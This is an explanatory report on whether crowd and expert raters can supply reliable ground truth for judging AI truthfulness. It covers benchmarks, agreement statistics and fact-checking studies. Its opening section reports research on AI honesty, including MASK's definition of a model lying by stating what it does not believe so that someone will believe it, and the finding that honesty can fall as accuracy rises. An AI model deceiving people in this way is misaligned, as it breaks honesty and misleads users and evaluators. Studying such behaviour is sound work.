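# How far crowdsourced judgments can be trusted as ground truth for AI truthfulness

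## Where crowd judgments enter the evaluation of AI truthfulness

Crowdsourcing means splitting a job into small tasks and offering them online to a large pool of people, usually for pay. AI researchers have used it for about two decades to label images and sort text, and they now also use it to judge whether what an AI system says is true. Some of the people who make these judgments, called raters, are specialists. Many are crowd workers, who are paid by the task or hour to label, rate or write online and usually have no training in the subject. Researchers then treat the raters' judgments as ground truth, meaning the correct answers used to score or train a system, so a rater's mistake becomes a mistake in the score or the model.

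### Truthfulness and honesty

A statement is truthful when it matches the facts. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a test of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, applies this standard strictly. "Libras have friendly personalities" counts as false because it holds only within astrology. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" qualifies. Because a model could earn a perfect truthfulness score by declining every question, the test scores informativeness separately.

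A system is honest if it states what it itself represents as true. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between the fact (T), the model's belief (B) and its statement (S). Accuracy compares B with T, and honesty compares S with B. A lie is a statement that differs from B and that the model makes in order to have someone believe it. A rater with a search engine compares S with T, which measures truthfulness without considering B.

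One TruthfulQA question asks whether coughing can effectively stop a heart attack. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, answered that coughing can help. The answer is false, but whether it is dishonest depends on what the model represents as true. Lin and colleagues wrote the questions to draw out "imitative falsehoods", false statements that are likely in the text a model learned from. A model that repeats one may well represent it as true, in which case it is honest but mistaken.

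Raters cannot see B, the model's belief, on their screens. Ren and colleagues first give the model a prompt with a reason to misstate a fact. To infer B, they then ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, adding two indirect questions if the fact has a yes-or-no form. They credit the model with a belief only if these answers are consistent. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers have no such insight into what a model assesses to be true.

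The difference matters in practice because accuracy and honesty can move in opposite directions. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that the computing power used in training had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy but −0.60 with honesty, so a rising score on a truthfulness test is not evidence that honesty is rising too.

The literature does not always distinguish honesty from truthfulness. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) defines honesty as the capacity to state "what they believe and what is factually accurate", which combines the two. In *Truthful AI*, Evans and colleagues (2021) describe AI "lies" as falsehoods that are actively selected for, without mentioning belief. Anyone using a dataset with a column labeled "honest" therefore needs to know what the raters saw. If they saw only the text of an answer, the column records at best how truthful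 the answer looked to them.

### Three uses of a label

When a rater judges GPT-3's answer about coughing, researchers can use the verdict as part of a benchmark's answer key, as a check on an automatic judge, or as preference data. A wrong verdict causes different problems in each case.

An answer key is the set of correct answers used to score every model on a benchmark. Lin and colleagues wrote their own, with a supporting source for each question, and asked two outside researchers to test it. One chose between a true and a false answer on 100 questions and disagreed with the key on 7%. The other answered 250 questions with internet access and a suggested time of two minutes each, and 6% of those answers were false according to the key. Lin and colleagues suspect that some of the disagreement came from mistakes by these researchers. Disagreement of this size hardly mattered in 2021, when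 the best model they tested gave 58% true answers, but it would matter a great deal when comparing models that score 93% and 96%.

OpenAI used hired annotators, whom it calls AI trainers, to build SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions with an answer key. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. One trainer wrote a question and its answer, and a second answered it without seeing the first answer. The team dropped the question if the two answers differed. A third trainer then answered 1,000 of the remaining questions, and an automatic grader marked 56 of those answers wrong. Of these, 15 were the grader's errors and 13 were the third trainer's. The other 28 exposed faults in the questions or the key, such as a question about the distance between two cities that did not specify driving or flying. From this,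 Wei and colleagues estimated the benchmark's error rate at around 3%. If a key lists a wrong answer as correct, every model that gives the right answer loses a point in every evaluation that uses the key.

Human grading is slow and expensive, so researchers often use an automatic judge, an AI model that grades AI outputs. They must then check its grades against human ones. Lin and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3 on about 22,000 combinations of question, answer and true-or-false label. It matched human verdicts 90–96% of the time on answers from models that were not included in its training data. If a rater marked the coughing answer true, using that label in training would push the judge towards accepting the myth, and using it in testing would penalize a judge that had correctly rejected it.

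SimpleQA's grader has an easier task because it only compares an answer with the key. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers and disagreed with two of the grades, though they did no formal study. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand and found 86.4% agreement with their automatic pipeline, with a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points either way.

In preference data, raters pick the better of two answers without marking either one true or false. A reward model learns to predict these choices and provides the signal for training another model. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowd workers chatted with Anthropic's models and chose the "more helpful and honest" of two responses at each turn. Suppose one response is a fluent paragraph on how to cough in rhythm until help arrives,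 and the other is a line that advises calling an ambulance. A rater who does not look the matter up may well prefer the paragraph, and the record will contain only the choice, not the reason. This worry is realistic, because Bai and colleagues told their workers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred responses with web links that did not work.

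### Reliability, validity and kappa

Most teams judge their labels by agreement, meaning how often raters give the same label to the same item. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality, interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects, and concluded that agreement alone cannot establish that labels are good. They borrow a distinction from the social sciences between reliability, which is whether a measurement comes out the same when repeated, and validity, which is whether it is correct. Raters who all misread an instruction in the same way, or who all grew up with the same myth, produce labels that are reliable but not valid.

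This is a shared error, in which many raters make the same mistake for the same reason, so adding raters does not remove it. Questions like the one about coughing are prone to it by design, but even a careful procedure can miss one. For SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues required sources from two different websites, and Wikipedia was among the sources for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions. If both sites carried the same mistake, all three trainers could agree on a wrong answer, and the 3% estimate would not include it.

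To test whether raters' labels are valid, a team needs something other than the raters' own votes to compare them with. Many teams get "gold" labels, often from experts, for a small part of the data and use those. Harvey and colleagues, following earlier work, call the raters' majority vote a "silver" label. They also point out that nobody would need raters if the truth were available for every item. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who extend the designers' own judgment from raters whose choices serve as evidence. On a question of fact, a label can only be evidence, and it may be strong or weak.

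Reliability still deserves measurement, since labels that change with the rater cannot all be right. Raw agreement exaggerates it, however, when one label is much more common than the other. Take two raters who each judge 200 claims. Each marks 90% of them true, and they agree on 85%:

| | Rater B: true | Rater B: false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: true | 165 | 15 | 180 |
| Rater A: false | 15 | 5 | 20 |
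| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

If both had assigned their labels at random in those proportions, they would both have said "true" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the claims and both "false" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Chance alone gives 82% agreement. Chance-corrected agreement, or kappa, is the share of the remaining room that the raters actually filled:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.17

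A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The bottom row of the table shows why the result is poor, since each rater marked 20 claims false but they agreed on only five of them. Ratings like these are close to useless for a team that wants to catch falsehoods, despite the 85% agreement. If each rater had marked half the claims true, chance agreement would have been 50% and the same 85% would have given a kappa of 0.70. Raw agreement therefore means little unless it is reported with the share of each label.

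Correcting for chance agreement changes how some published figures look. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers and the crowd workers agreed on about 63% of comparisons. If the two options win equally often, chance agreement is 50%, so kappa would be about 0.26. Researchers also use kappa to check automatic classifiers. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, compared an AI classifier with human labels on 100 items and obtained a kappa of 0.76. Even a high kappa only measures reliability, since two raters who both believe the coughing story can reach a kappa of 1.

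### Who does the work

The best-known source of crowd labels is Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an open marketplace launched in 2005, where clients posted small jobs for workers to take. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026), a former full-time worker on the platform, lists surveys, data collection, AI training and content moderation among the tasks and describes the pay as typically too low. Many jobs paid a few cents, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*, and clients owed nothing until they accepted the work. Amazon's documentation lists more than 500,000 workers in 190 countries, but this count is not recent.

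Research panels such as Prolific cater to academics, who can filter a pool of vetted participants by country, demographic traits or record of approved work. Sehgal and colleagues put Prolific's active pool at about 102,000 people in the United States and 54,000 in the United Kingdom.

AI companies increasingly hire contractors through data firms. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test and hired about 40 people through the freelance site Upwork and the data firm Scale AI. Companies have since moved towards hiring professionals. The data firm Mercor says about 30,000 of them work on its platform each week, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"). Recruiters have offered civil rights attorneys $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs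 Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

A project can recruit workers from more than one source and still get most of its data from a few people. Bai and colleagues used both Mechanical Turk and Upwork. To decide which Mechanical Turk workers to keep, they looked at the most prolific, roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data.

Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers on 30 July 2026, as The Decoder reported in *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*. Amazon later set its permanent closure for 30 September 2026. Datasets built there remain in use. Mechanical Turk workers supplied about 80% of the preference data that Bai and colleagues collected, part of which Anthropic released as HH-RLHF. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models, draws 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF but does not train on the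 workers' preferences. Other researchers still score models against those preferences. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), an audit of the 8,552 comparisons in the test portion flagged 450 as suspect, and an AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged the human label wrong in 191 of them. Once the marketplace closes, researchers can no longer check an old label in the most direct way, by giving the same task to the same pool of workers again.

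Labels from any of these workforces can go wrong in four main ways. Careless raters click through without reading, which adds noise or a bias towards whichever option is quickest to choose. The platform also determines who takes part, and Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* that the quality of human answers varied substantially with the type of platform. Careful raters may lack the expertise to see that a fluent legal or medical answer is false. Finally, raters may hand the task to an AI model. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) suspected 83.7% of participants in a small Mechanical Turk survey of doing this, compared with 8% in the same survey on Prolific. Sehgal and colleagues matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers to their submissions and found such help in 1% of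 the submissions.

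## Which claims groups of non-experts can judge

Most of the evidence on which claims non-experts can judge comes from experiments in which lay raters and professional fact-checkers assessed the same news articles and politicians' statements. Researchers treated the professionals' verdicts as ground truth, so the results show how closely a crowd agrees with professionals. They are evidence about truth only to the extent that the professionals are right.

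### The best case for crowds

In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) asked 1,128 Americans on Mechanical Turk to rate articles based on the headline and opening lines. Facebook supplied 796 articles that its software had selected because they dealt with civic or health topics, looked likely to be misleading or had spread widely. The researchers dropped those without a factual claim in the headline or opening lines and drew 207 at random from the rest. Each worker rated 20 articles, spending about 36 seconds on each, and half of the workers also saw the publisher's web domain. Three professional fact-checkers rated all 207 articles after researching them online.

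The fact-checkers' accuracy scores had an average correlation of 0.62 with one another, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The researchers then compared the average scores of politically balanced crowds of different sizes with the fact-checkers' average. When workers saw the publisher, a crowd of eight reached a correlation of 0.58, which is statistically indistinguishable from 0.62. When they didn't see the publisher, it took 12 workers to match the fact-checkers in this sense. With 22 workers and the publisher shown, the correlation rose to 0.66, significantly above 0.62.

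This comparison favours the crowd, however. Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, point out that the crowd's target was the average of three fact-checkers, while each fact-checker's target was a single colleague. An average is easier to match because individual quirks partly cancel out. If the three sets of scores are equally spread and correlate at 0.62, a crowd's correlation with their average exceeds its typical correlation with one fact-checker by this factor:

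1 / √((1 + 2 × 0.62) / 3) ≈ 1.16

The 0.66 for 22 workers then corresponds to about 0.57 with a single fact-checker, a little below 0.62. Allen and colleagues give directly comparable figures in an appendix, and the crowd falls slightly short of one fact-checker there too. This is still a strong result, given that the workers read only two or three lines and looked nothing up.

A team cannot use a correlation to decide which articles to label true, so Allen and colleagues tested how well the crowd's average score separated articles that the fact-checkers most often called true from all the others. They used AUC ("area under the curve"), which measures this separation across every possible cut-off score. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen true article outscores a randomly chosen article from the other group. Suppose three true articles score 5.8, 5.1 and 4.0, and two others score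 4.4 and 2.9. The true article scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5.

With 26 workers per article, the AUC was 0.86 when workers saw the publisher and 0.83 when they did not, and larger crowds did hardly any better. But AUC only measures how well the crowd ranks articles, and labeling them requires a cut-off. Allen and colleagues set a cut-off using some articles and tested it on others. Where all three fact-checkers agreed, the crowd classified 82.6% of the test articles correctly. An error rate of 17% on the clearest articles is acceptable for deciding what a professional should check next, but far too high for an answer key. By comparison, Wei and colleagues put the error rate of SimpleQA's key at around 3%.

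Allen and colleagues warn that individual workers often misjudged headlines even when the crowd did well, so their study gives little reason to trust a dataset with only one rating per item.

### Disagreement among fact-checkers as a ceiling

The crowd did much worse on articles that professional fact-checkers disagreed about. Its AUC levelled off at 0.90 to 0.92 on the 102 articles on which the fact-checkers were unanimous and at 0.74 to 0.78 on the other 105. Accuracy fell to 74.2% in a set containing only disputed articles.

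The three fact-checkers often disagreed. They all chose the same category (true, misleading, false or can't tell) for 49.3% of the articles and three different ones for 8.7%. Their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.38. Allen and colleagues discussed a trial batch with them and found reasoned disagreements, not carelessness. The fact-checkers agreed less on political articles, where their ratings had a correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.69 for the rest. Allen and colleagues cite similar figures from other research on established organisations, including a correlation of 0.66 between FactCheck.org and PolitiFact and, in another study, agreement as low as 0.47.

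Disagreement among fact-checkers limits how closely any crowd's ratings can match theirs. If each fact-checker's rating is the truth plus an independent error, two fact-checkers whose ratings correlate at 0.62 would each correlate at √0.62, or about 0.79, with the truth. Even a crowd that rated every article correctly would therefore correlate at only about 0.79 with either fact-checker.

In practice, raters' errors are not fully independent, so Resnick and colleagues model a rating as the truth, plus an offset shared by a whole group of raters, plus noise peculiar to the individual. Averaging removes the noise but leaves the offset, which is the shared error described in the previous section. Their data fit this model. Two random groups of 18 lay raters correlated at 0.94 with each other but only 0.74 with a journalist. By the same reasoning, the correlation with a journalist could have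 reached at most about 0.81. The crowd's answer was therefore very stable but somewhat different from the journalists'.

A team can estimate how many claims will divide experts by having two or three experts independently judge a sample, though nobody can tell in advance which claims those will be. If the experts split on half of the sample, a larger crowd will not produce a trustworthy answer key for that half.

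### Fresh stories from unreliable sites

A harder test by a group at New York University produced a less favourable result. In *Moderating with the Mob*, Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) had ordinary Americans and professional fact-checkers judge 135 popular articles from low-quality news sites within 72 hours of publication. About 90 people recruited through a survey firm rated each article, for a total of 12,883 ratings. The ground truth was the fact-checkers' most common verdict on each article.

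*A Modest Ox* (Sanderson and Tucker, 2021) reports that the most common answer in random and politically balanced crowds matched the professionals' verdict on fewer than 63% of articles. A single professional matched the verdict of the others on 72.8%. Limiting the crowd to people with high political knowledge raised its score only to 64%. The best machine-learning methods, which used the crowd's ratings as input, reached 68%, compared with 69.4% for professionals on the same articles.

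Sanderson and Tucker name three differences that might explain why Allen and colleagues' crowd did better: which articles were chosen, how old the articles were, and how much of the text the raters saw. Later studies have partly tested each one.

All of the New York articles came from sites known for publishing false stories, while Facebook's selection included mainstream outlets. Resnick and colleagues had new workers rate 368 articles drawn from both collections and compared their ratings with those of four journalists. On the 98 articles from fringe sites, lay raters agreed less with the journalists, but the journalists also agreed less with one another. Nineteen or more lay raters still outperformed a panel of three journalists. Poor sources therefore seem to make articles harder for everyone to judge, and do not explain why a crowd would do worse than professionals.

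Resnick and colleagues collected their ratings weeks or months after publication, so their study does not show how an article's freshness affects people's judgments. In a working paper, *An Ecologically and Externally Valid Approach to Assessing Belief in Popular Misinformation*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues in the New York group found that people rated fresh false articles as true 33.2% of the time and fresh true articles as true 62.0% of the time. When new people rated the same 37 false articles three to six months later, belief in them was, if anything, higher. Time alone does not appear to make raters more accurate when they only read the articles.

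Searching for evidence may help raters more once an article has been out for a while. In *Testing the Effect of Information on Discerning the Veracity of News* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023), encouraging people to search within 48 hours of publication increased their belief in both true and false articles. A companion study, *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase its Perceived Veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023), estimated the increase for false news at about 20%, mostly among people whose search engines returned poor results. Resnick and colleagues found that workers who searched did better on older articles. It took about eight workers who only read the article to match one journalist, and even 54 could not match two. About 15 workers who also had to find and link a piece of evidence matched a panel of three. Some of that gain may come from selection,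 because fewer candidates passed the entry test for the search version. But the results most likely differ from those for new articles because corrections and follow-up reports had appeared by the time these workers searched.

The amount of text is the weakest of the three explanations. In the 2023 experiment on information, people judged recent news articles better after reading the whole text than after reading only the headline and opening. By that measure, Allen and colleagues put their crowd at a disadvantage by not showing it the full articles. But in the working paper, people who read eight false articles in full seemed more inclined to believe them than people who saw only the headlines.

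Part of the gap between the two studies may be due to chance. Resnick and colleagues calculated that, with 135 articles, an accuracy of about 65% has a margin of error of 8 percentage points either way. Allen and colleagues' crowd also does slightly worse than a single fact-checker when both are measured against the same target. The two studies therefore disagree mainly about how far a crowd falls short of one professional.

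In the working paper, people were also about 9.5 percentage points less likely to believe a false article about politics than one about science or human interest. Much of the research on crowds uses political claims, so its results may not apply to a general truthfulness dataset.

### Politicians' statements and COVID-19

Researchers in Italy and Australia have studied shorter claims, mostly statements by US politicians that the website PolitiFact had already checked. PolitiFact rates statements on six levels from "pants on fire" to "true", and most of these studies also report accuracy after merging the levels into true and false. Three of these studies, all on Mechanical Turk, reported accuracies between 57% and 63%, not far above guessing, while another on the same platform reached 84%.

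One reason to distrust the higher figure is that the workers could look up the answer. *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (Roitero, Soprano and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 73% of them used PolitiFact's own website as their source. A later study in the programme removed fact-checkers' pages from the search results. A team that tests a crowd on published fact-checks can easily make the mistake of leaving those pages in, which tests whether workers can find a verdict instead of reaching their own.

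Roitero and colleagues tested recent claims, using 60 statements about COVID-19 from February to early April 2020, ten from each PolitiFact truth level. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to rate each statement, link a source and explain their rating, then repeated the task three times over four months with both new and returning workers. The workers could separate true from false statements, and their combined ratings agreed well with the experts'. How long after a statement it was rated strongly affected the quality of the ratings. Soprano (2023), whose doctoral thesis *In Crowd Veritas* covers this work, reports that judgments improved over time and that workers' experience also mattered.

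In *Crowdsourced Fact-checking* (2024), La Barbera, Maddalena and colleagues returned to two of the studies with poor results and tried to make the method work. They used 120 statements from 2022, recruited 200 workers on Prolific instead of Mechanical Turk, shortened the questionnaires and led workers through the task in separate steps. Ten workers rated each statement. Krippendorff's alpha in the table is another chance-corrected measure of agreement, and it can account for how far apart two ratings are.

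| | Two earlier studies | La Barbera and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, true or false | 57.1% and 58.0% | 81.7% |
| Alpha, combined ratings with experts | 0.20 and 0.07 | 0.68 |
| Alpha, among workers | 0.09 and 0.04 | 0.22 |

The improvement is large, but its cause is unknown. The platform, the task, the pay and the statements all changed together, and La Barbera and colleagues say they did not try to separate their effects. The newer statements may have helped because the links and news coverage were still online. Workers in the older studies relied heavily on Wikipedia, whereas the new workers mostly cited newspapers.

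Agreement among the workers remained low even in the successful version, with an alpha of 0.22, but the averaged ratings were right four times out of five. A team that looked only at alpha might have discarded the data. The averages also worked better for the two-way split than for the six levels, where workers did not seem to understand neighbouring labels in the same way (a later section covers the choice of scale).

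### Which raters agreed with fact-checkers

Allen and colleagues found that raters agreed more closely with fact-checkers if they had more political knowledge, preferred the Democratic Party, or scored higher on cognitive reflection, the tendency to think again before accepting a gut answer. Yet limiting a crowd of 26 to the better half on any of these traits did not significantly improve its results, because the weaker raters' errors mostly cancel out in a large crowd. Selection did roughly halve the number of raters needed to match the fact-checkers, so its main benefit is saving money. In the New York crowds, high political knowledge likewise brought a gain of only a point or two.

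In the working paper, whether raters believed a false article depended most on their familiarity with the story and their political agreement with it. Holding other traits constant, people were 22 percentage points more likely to believe it if they had heard the story before, and 16 points more likely if its slant matched their own politics. Each extra point on a cognitive reflection test scored from 0 to 4 lowered the likelihood of belief by only 2 percentage points, and each decade of age lowered it by about 3. Education, income, gender and digital literacy had no clear effect. A bonus of $1 for each correct answer slightly increased belief in false articles, which suggests that lack of effort was not the main problem.

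Angelucci and Prat (2024), in *Is Journalistic Truth Dead?*, found a different ranking. They showed people one true and one fake political story; 47% confidently chose the true one, 3% the fake one, and the rest were unsure. Success differed greatly between socioeconomic groups, while the effect of a story matching a person's partisanship was up to ten times smaller. General knowledge of the news may matter more when choosing between two stories than when rating one. A screening question that works for one type of claim may therefore fail for another.

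Party preference is a poor basis for selecting raters, even where it predicts agreement with experts. In La Barbera and colleagues' study, Democrats and independents were right about 76% of the time and Republicans 65%, but the whole crowd did better than any of the three groups. The researchers attribute this to diversity, though the full crowd also had more ratings per statement. Resnick and colleagues found that liberal raters agreed more with the journalists, but could not tell whether these raters judged better or shared the journalists' political leanings. A team that picked raters by party might therefore copy its experts' bias into the labels.

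### From news to AI answers

Allen and colleagues note that a crowd's success depends on which falsehoods it has to judge. Almost anyone can reject the statement that the earth is a cube, but far fewer people know whether the Pacific is 34,000 or 36,000 feet deep at its deepest point. AI errors are often hard to spot in the same way as a wrong ocean depth. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) examined 50 conversations. Of the 12 responses that made factual claims, nine contained at least one error. Many wrong numbers were close to the right ones, and some invented book titles carried the names of real authors. Twice, the user picked the option with the most mistakes. One user, an expert on Italian comics, did catch the model inventing things. The sample is tiny, but a quick reading will not expose errors like these.

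Some of the errors were "zombie statistics" that reputable references such as Encyclopaedia Britannica have also repeated, so raters who look one up may find it confirmed.

False AI answers are harder to detect when they are well written, because people use bad writing as a warning sign. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 58% of the participants who had met false AI output named poor content quality as the main way they recognised it. Evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied heavily on an answer's length, formality and number of citations, though they were a small, specialised group from a single institution. People trained in the subject can also miss false answers. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) cites a study in which medical trainees detected AI hallucinations with 55% accuracy, and 44.2% in complex cases.

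Not seeing the source may matter less than one would expect. Allen and colleagues found that showing the publisher raised their correlations by only 0.03 to 0.06. However, the New York group found that source information helped most when people visited the article's web page, where they could also see the design and advertisements. A chatbot presents true and false answers in the same layout, so raters lose those clues too.

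Answers that mix true and false claims differ more from the material in the news studies. Allen and colleagues kept only articles with a factual claim in the headline or opening, so workers had a short, fairly definite claim to judge. A paragraph from an AI model may contain ten correct details and one wrong date. A single rating for that paragraph depends on whether the rater notices the date and how much weight they give it, so two careful raters can give different ratings even if they agree on all the facts.

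Raters can look things up. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 US adults, many of whom reported comparing AI output with other online sources. The survey did not measure how often these checks succeed. The experiments on fresh news suggest that success depends on what the search returns. Crowds should therefore be better at checking AI answers about well-documented subjects than answers about last week's events or obscure people.

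Agreement is much higher when raters receive the correct answer. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), annotators compared AI answers with a reference answer and consulted outside evidence where the reference was not enough. They agreed on 271 of 300 items, with a kappa of 0.81. For *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators judged the output of 17 models against verified answers and supporting evidence, with a kappa between 0.94 and 0.98 for every model. These figures are weak evidence of whether the same people could have spotted the errors without that help.

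None of these studies of AI answers establishes how many lay raters it takes to match an expert. Allen and colleagues' figures of eight and 12 raters apply to news headlines, so a team that wants a crowd to judge AI answers without a reference needs to find its own number by comparing crowd ratings with expert labels in a pilot.

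## When the subject needs an expert

Lay raters could judge news headlines partly because most adults know something about the people and events in them. Far fewer know whether two drugs interact or whether an equation has the right sign. Raters who don't know the subject of a technical answer can look it up, guess, or go by how the answer sounds. Better pay and closer attention improve some of this work, but they don't give raters the knowledge they lack.

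### Searching, guessing and going by impression

The best-known test of whether web searching can make up for a lack of expertise is GPQA, a set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry that Rein and colleagues published in 2024. Specialists wrote the questions to be "Google-proof". *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) recounts that people who held or were pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting questions they later identified as flawed. Highly skilled people from outside the field had unrestricted web access and spent over 30 minutes on average, but got only 34% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

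Suppose raters know a share k of the answers and guess evenly among the four options on the rest. Their accuracy is then

k + (1 − k) / 4

An accuracy of 34% gives k = 0.12, and 65% gives k ≈ 0.53. On this simple model, capable outsiders could work out about one question in eight with half an hour of searching. They were neither careless nor rushed, so a bonus or an attention check would probably have made little difference.

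GPQA is an extreme case because its writers chose questions that a search would not settle, and many questions that people ask chatbots are easier to look up. AI developers often report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers got right and most non-experts got wrong. This selection accounts for part of the gap between the two groups on that subset.

The nearest direct evidence on judging by impression comes from ratings of summaries. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares crowd workers with experts on coherence, relevance, fluency and consistency (whether a summary sticks to the facts in its source). The crowd's ratings did not separate the four criteria, as would be expected if workers formed a single impression and used it for all four ratings. Agreement with the experts was measured by alpha, which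 is negative when there is more disagreement than chance would produce. On consistency, the crowd's median rating had an alpha of −0.35, while Gemma 3, a Google AI model used as an automatic judge, reached 0.65. Some of the crowd's disagreement with the experts may reflect how each group used the scale, because the experts gave mostly high consistency scores and the crowd spread its scores more evenly.

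Checking a summary against its source takes careful reading more than specialist knowledge, so closer attention could fix much of that failure. Experts need reminders to check sources too. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten specialists tested an AI system that answers questions about scholarly papers, and only one deliberately checked its citations. The others found wrong citations by accident. Clear instructions and enough paid time can get a rater to open every reference, but a rater who does not understand the paper may still misjudge whether it supports the claim.

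### Scientific definitions with and without experts

*ReproHum #0033-05* (Florescu, Micluța-Câmpeanu et al., 2025), a study from the University of Bucharest, repeated an earlier evaluation of 300 definitions of scientific terms written by three language models. Two raters marked whether each definition contained a factual error and, if so, how serious it was, from 1 to 4. In the repeat, the raters were doctoral students in psychology, who were told to search the internet when unsure. The researchers then used raters trained in the subjects, giving the medical definitions to two medical students and the physics definitions to a physics student and a physicist with a doctorate.

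| Raters | Definitions | Both found an error | Raters split | Alpha, any error | Alpha, severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 300 | 40.0% | 20.0% | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Psychology students | 300 | 54.0% | 24.0% | 0.466 | 0.132 |
| Medical students | 174 | 58.6% | 14.4% | 0.682 | 0.507 |
| Physics raters | 42 | 92.9% | 2.4% | 0.790 | 0.369 |

Agreement was higher among the experts, but the comparison is rough because each expert pair rated only its own field while the psychologists rated everything. The physics figure is also sensitive to a single rating. Those two raters disagreed about one definition and both accepted only two. If they had also disagreed about one of those two, alpha would have dropped from 0.79 to 0.48. The medical result is less sensitive, with 25 disagreements over 174 definitions.

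The study had no answer key, so none of these figures measures accuracy, but the choice of raters still changed the conclusion. In the original study, both raters found errors in 16%, 33% and 67% of the three models' definitions, which is a clear ranking. The psychologists' figures for the same models were 57%, 51% and 54%, which would give a developer no good reason to prefer any of the three.

Pay does not seem to explain the psychologists' low agreement. Florescu and colleagues paid them for an estimated six hours at £12 an hour, and they reported finishing in about three. Raters in all three groups said that clearer examples and a better understanding of the terminology would have helped. Expertise helped less with the severity ratings, where agreement even among the medical students was only 0.507, so hiring specialists may not make a vague scale reliable.

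### Who counts as an expert

Recruiting workers by self-reported expertise can fail. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) asked people to decide whether "they" in a sentence referred to one person or several. Prolific workers who had declared expertise in the English language got 68.5% right, and those who had not got 69.0%. Local students with a background in the subject got 80.8%. The researchers suspect that Prolific's description of the category did not make clear that it meant linguistics. A short test using real task items with known answers would reveal whether workers had the right expertise before a team paid for their labels.

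Even experts may know only part of their subject well. For *ChemExplain* (2026), a benchmark of chemistry questions drawn from research papers, eight chemists answered 600 questions without seeing the papers. They averaged 73.3%, while one scored 94.1% on questions from his own field. A team that needs labels on one branch of chemistry may therefore need chemists who specialize in that branch.

A panel can make up for some of this. At least five of the eight chemists chose the benchmark's answer on 94.0% of the questions. If each chemist had a 73.3% chance of choosing it on each question, independently of the others, at least five would have done so on only about 86%. The higher figure suggests that they tended to miss different questions, as people with different specialties would. When two or three of them missed a question, they picked different wrong answers 77.5% of the time. A vote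 mostly cancels out scattered errors like these, but not shared ones.

### How often physicians agree

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of AI answers to health questions, provides one of the largest sets of specialist ratings. Physicians marked whether an answer met a stated criterion, on matters such as emergency referrals or asking for missing information. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. The judgments cover 29,511 pairs of an answer and a criterion, 94% of which had exactly two raters.

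The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Since they marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, kappa is only about 0.36 if each case is treated as a pair of ratings. That is close to the 0.38 among the three professional fact-checkers in Allen and colleagues' news study, though the two tasks are too different for the small gap to mean anything. GPT-4.1, acting as grader, agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

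Removing strict or lenient physicians would hardly reduce disagreement. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual raters, the disagreement rate fell by 0.06 percentage points. They also found no benefit from matching cases to physicians' specialties, but they had to infer specialties from work patterns, so this test could easily have missed a real effect.

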